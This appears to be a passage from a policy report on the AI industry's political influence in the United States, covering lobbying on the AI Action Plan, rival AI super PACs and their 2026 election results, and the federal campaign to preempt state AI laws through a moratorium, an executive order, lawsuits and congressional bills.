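On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the plan, and the administration published the plan that July. OpenAI's written requests can be compared with the plan more directly than lobbying totals can.

| OpenAI's request | The administration's decision in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws for companies that work voluntarily with the federal government | Agencies should take a state's AI rules into account when awarding AI funds; no preemption | Small part granted |
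| Protection for training models on copyrighted material | Nothing on copyright | Not granted |
| Easier chip exports to friendly countries, within a revised version of Biden's three-tier system | Government support for exporting American chips, models and software together; the administration had already abandoned the tiers | Partly granted |
| Faster construction of data centres and power supplies | Quicker environmental permits, federal land and a larger electricity grid | Largely granted |
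| Faster adoption of AI across the government | Access to frontier models for federal employees whose work could benefit, and simpler purchasing | Largely granted |

OpenAI did best on requests that the administration had its own reasons to grant. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, and Biden had already ordered agencies to offer federal land for data centres. OpenAI got little from the plan on copyright and state laws, where it needed the government to override the claims of authors or state legislatures. Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from, but his remark does not bind the courts deciding the question.

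The administration also included measures that parts of the industry had reason to dislike. It proposed exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips and said the government should buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". The comparison therefore counts against the coalition's claim that "Big Tech interests" wrote the plan, at least if OpenAI was one of them. It doesn't rule out a smaller influence on the sections about construction and government purchasing.

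### The rival super PACs

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, announcing $100 million or more in funding. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would preempt state AI laws. Andreessen and Horowitz have each given it $25 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Other supporters include the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. Filings released in January 2026 showed receipts of $50.8 million (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026), so a good part of the money announced at launch must have been pledges.

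The network supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. This lets it seek allies in both parties without asking Democratic donors to pay for Republican advertisements, or the reverse. It copied the approach from Fairshake, which in 2024 spent heavily against a few critics of cryptocurrency and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties.

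Meta has its own super PACs and has committed $65 million to state races, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. One operates only in California, while the American Technology Excellence Project works in other states. These groups can affect federal policy only indirectly. If they help elect state legislators who oppose AI regulation, Meta will have less need for Congress to preempt state laws.

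Public First formed later in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Two former congressmen lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, and like Leading the Future it has an arm for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. A second gift of $20 million followed in July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

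Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money for election campaigns. That condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Carson says the network had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's first gift, so it is also wrong to treat Public First as merely Anthropic's political arm.

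Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election money, says these donations let a small group drown out ordinary voters. But the total includes Anthropic's donations, so it combines money for stricter AI rules with money against them.

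### The Alex Bores race

The networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the modified version that became law. It still spent about $8 million against Bores, whose views it called extreme.

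Groups that wanted stronger AI safeguards spent more in support of Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. How much more depends on who counted, when, and which groups they included:

- Newsday (2026), in an Associated Press story published before the vote, put spending by groups partly funded by Anthropic at more than $10 million. It listed separately a $3.5 million pledge from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor.
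- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave roughly $13 million for the Public First network alone, while Stan later put that network's spending at about $15 million.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gave $19 million for all the super PACs that favour AI safety.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, by 35.0% to 39.1%. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, supported him, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

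Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, but did not get a more favourable congressman. Public First, which had backed Bores, found the winner acceptable; Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* cites polls from March that put him at 11% or 20%, depending on which network had paid for them. Publicity from the attacks may have helped him, but so did the millions spent in his favour, and nobody has separated the two effects.

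### The November results

AI and crypto groups had already spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois in March, and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The admission is striking because OpenAI's president was one of the main donors, though Altman also had reason to distance the company from an unpopular campaign.

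Leading the Future did no better in the general election on 3 November. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan calls this the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general-election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network had supported in the closest races also lost.

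AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, very little of it on close races in November. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that $50.7 million had gone to primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

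A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of what the money achieved. A super PAC can give modest sums to dozens of candidates who are certain to win, then count each victory as a success. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White found the same pattern among the AI super PACs, which won all their safe races but spent most of their money in competitive races on candidates who lost.

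Even a win in a close race would not prove that the money made the difference, and the losses are similarly hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans in close races may have lost because of the national swing, regardless of what AI groups spent. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, but AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in Blue Rose Research polling earlier in the year.

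Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", without mentioning its own losses, including the Bores race. White writes that the AI and crypto industries both deny having lost. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that after Bores lost the June primary, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said the network would keep supporting candidates who favoured a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

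### The threat of spending

Election money can affect legislation without changing who wins. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs partly aim to signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. No super PAC would then need to spend against that legislator, so neither election results nor spending records would show the effect.

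Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* describes how Fairshake used this method in 2024 by spending heavily against Katie Porter, a Democratic Senate candidate in California. Porter finished third in the state's all-party primary, from which only the top two candidates advance. The following year, 18 Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act, a digital currency law that the crypto industry wanted. Fear of Fairshake may have influenced some of them, but others had supported such a law for years.

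The threat has not yet produced a comparable result for AI. Lasher promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. On the day of the New York primary, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had openly attacked AI super PACs, won a state Senate contest in Utah. But Lasher and Fiefia had already taken a public position, so their cases are weak evidence about colleagues who might have stayed silent. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice. A better test would be whether legislators in districts where the network spent or threatened to spend money became less willing to sponsor AI bills than similar legislators elsewhere.

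## How far has the industry got in overriding state AI laws?

The AI Action Plan did little to free companies from state AI laws. The administration and its allies in Congress have since gone much further, though they have not yet passed a law overriding the state ones.

### The case for one national rulebook

A company that sells an AI product online usually has customers in every state, so it may have to follow every state's rules. Each new law adds legal costs and paperwork, which are hardest on start-ups. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Trump's executive order of December 2025 is based on this argument.

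Supporters also say AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution allows Congress to regulate. A Texas developer may have to redesign its product to comply with a California law, though Texans cannot vote out the legislators who wrote it. Supporters add that any delay helps China.

Evidence on compliance costs is limited, and most of it concerns privacy laws. Economists working for California's attorney general estimated in 2019 that the state's privacy law would initially cost $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. A firm of five would pay $10,000 per employee, and the larger firm less than $4,000. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes money from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that 50 separate state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years.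 But only about 20 states have passed such laws, and many copied each other's wording.

The start-up argument is stronger for some AI laws than for others. Colorado's original AI Act covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and mortgages. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) lists the risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews that the Act would have required of employers. A small company building hiring software could reasonably fear 50 different state versions of these requirements.

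The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and their main duties fall on large developers. The leading labs were publishing safety frameworks before any state required it, so it's hard to see how these laws would let China catch up.

Opponents reply that Congress would remove state rules without supplying federal ones. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* makes this objection to Trump and to Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Raw Story is partisan, but it is right that no federal AI law exists to replace the state ones. General laws against fraud and discrimination would still apply to AI companies, but they don't require a developer to report losing control of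 its model. Preempting state AI laws without replacing them would resemble the override of state mortgage laws that Carpenter and Moss class as corrosive capture.

### The ten-year moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban spared laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it set no federal standards to replace the laws it blocked. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, then said she had not known about the ban. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the ban.

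Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme had $42.45 billion to help states extend internet access, and states that enforced AI laws would have risked losing their share. After the Senate's parliamentarian objected, Cruz limited the condition to $500 million of new money. Democrats argued that his wording still put the original $42.45 billion at risk.

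Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to keep her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could claim that almost any rule did so. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it would not protect children, artists and conservatives from technology companies.

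On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the result to opposition from both parties. The margin exaggerates that opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise collapsed. Still, the industry's largest companies had lobbied a Republican Congress for the ban and failed to get it.

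Republican leaders tried again that November with the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Trump urged Congress to put a national AI standard in the bill or pass one separately, and Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign for such a standard. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress in opposition. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for preemption, and Congress passed it without the provision.

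### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted alone. His order gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to review state laws and identify "onerous" ones.
- States with onerous laws would lose access to leftover BEAD money, roughly $20 billion nationwide, and agencies could put similar conditions on other grants.
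- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to consider federal standards or policies that would override state rules.
- The president's advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The draft law was to leave alone state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions covered only the request for legislation, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a law on any of those subjects.

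The order also required the attorney general and the commerce secretary to consult Sacks, which gave an investor in AI companies a formal role in deciding which state laws the government would challenge. This is the most direct link between private investments and government power in the preemption campaign. But Sacks may not have needed to persuade Trump, who had already called for a single federal standard when he launched the AI Action Plan in July.

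Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed each federal move since then. The argument about interstate commerce is also weaker in court than in Congress. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected pork came from other states.

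### The task force and the courts

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. Its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department's review was due by 11 March.

Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law. Colorado's law was the only state law that Trump's order had criticised by name. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not answer when asked whether the suit was part of the work the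 order required.

The Colorado act required companies to guard against discrimination by their algorithms but exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) objected to that exemption and said such laws force models to "produce false results or promote ideological bias". Compliance costs were not its main argument. Its objection was as much a conservative cause as an industry one, which suggests that the administration had its own reasons for helping xAI.

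Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May, before the court had decided whether the original act was lawful, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the new law removed many important requirements for safety and testing.

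Colorado's retreat is the industry's biggest gain from the campaign so far, but the federal lawsuit probably explains only part of it. The state was already revising its act before Trump signed his order. Polis had signed the act in 2024 with reservations, legislators had postponed it, and local businesses wanted changes too.

xAI has done worse elsewhere. In July it sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department backed the company in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On 4 September the judge refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's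 *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI has appealed.

A federal court in California also refused xAI an injunction against a law requiring developers to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* covers the company's appeal. These rulings leave both laws in force for now but do not settle whether they are constitutional.

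The FTC took a different approach, voting on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only tells the public how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it unclear whether the task force or the FTC would get a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

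### The bills of 2026

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said the framework offered little protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption.

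| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules it would add | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Safety plans and independent audits for large developers | Sponsors moved its frontier rules into a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | New duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Safety plans, licensed evaluators and emergency orders | Introduced in the House but not passed |
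| Senate draft (September) | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Not passed |
| Trahan's revision (November) | Only laws less protective than the federal one | A revised FRONTIER Act | A proposal |

The June draft would override state laws on developing AI but not laws on using or deploying it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would preempt California's training-data law and "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* claims that the draft would not override the frontier laws, but the account from Trahan's office is more reliable because Trahan is the draft's sponsor.

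Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft traded away child safety and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration, because the draft adds federal duties and exempts state laws on the use of models. But the line between developing and using a model isn't clear. If a state required chatbots to respond safely to suicidal children, for example, a company could argue that the law regulates how it trains the model.

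Brad Carson, who leads Public First and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that it was the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but that its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall.

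Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the preemption targets state frontier-safety laws and preserves laws on deployment, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire government-licensed evaluators. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend it, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations.

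Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported the bill after the change, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Some supporters still wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. That condition is sensible because the Commerce Department would first have to write several of the rules and could miss its 180-day deadlines.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were also negotiating a bill in September that combined preemption with a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's leaked draft, which would override some state laws, followed in October. Large developers that want one national rulebook may now have to accept stricter oversight than any state has imposed on them. The 2025 moratorium would have given them relief from state laws without that stricter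 oversight.

On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. This would protect residents of states with strong laws, but it would not give companies a single set of rules. Courts or officials would also have to decide which laws count as more protective, for example when a state requires fewer audits than the federal law but faster incident reports. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

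Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a broad override with weak federal rules has little chance of passing. But Trump could veto a bill that let states keep stricter laws. If neither side compromises, state laws will remain the main source of binding AI rules.

### State officials and the split on the right

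State officials of both parties have resisted preemption from the start. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general opposed the moratorium. In June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and more than 200 state legislators from both parties also opposed it. These officials had their own powers to defend, so their opposition doesn't prove that every state law is good. But most of them did not object to federal regulation of AI. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

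The Republican governors' letter reflected a wider split on the right. Sacks, Cruz and Andreessen see state regulation as a threat to American companies and to the country's lead over China. Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri distrust those companies and fear for workers and children. Bannon campaigned against the moratorium on his podcast, and Hawley opposed it in the Senate. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech".

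Federal pressure seems to have worked best on Republican legislatures. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and the bill did not pass. Florida's Senate passed an AI bill that DeSantis wanted, but the state House did not take it up in the regular session, and its speaker preferred to leave the subject to Washington. Democratic-led states still passed laws. New York enacted the RAISE Act days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois passed its frontier law in 2026. Republican legislators had more reason to fear a dispute with Trump, while Democrats could gain politically from one. The federal government may therefore have prevented some state laws through lawsuits and funding conditions without winning in court.

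### What the public wants

The public favours AI regulation by wide margins in polls, though many pollsters do not ask about the states. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI quickly with fewer rules.

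In a self-funded survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, Pew Research Center found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but 62% also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

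A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies in late 2025 found that about three times as many respondents opposed blocking state AI laws as supported it. The institute is a conservative group that had campaigned against preemption. Answers to such questions also depend heavily on the wording, since a voter can want one national standard and still object to suspending state laws before Congress has written it.
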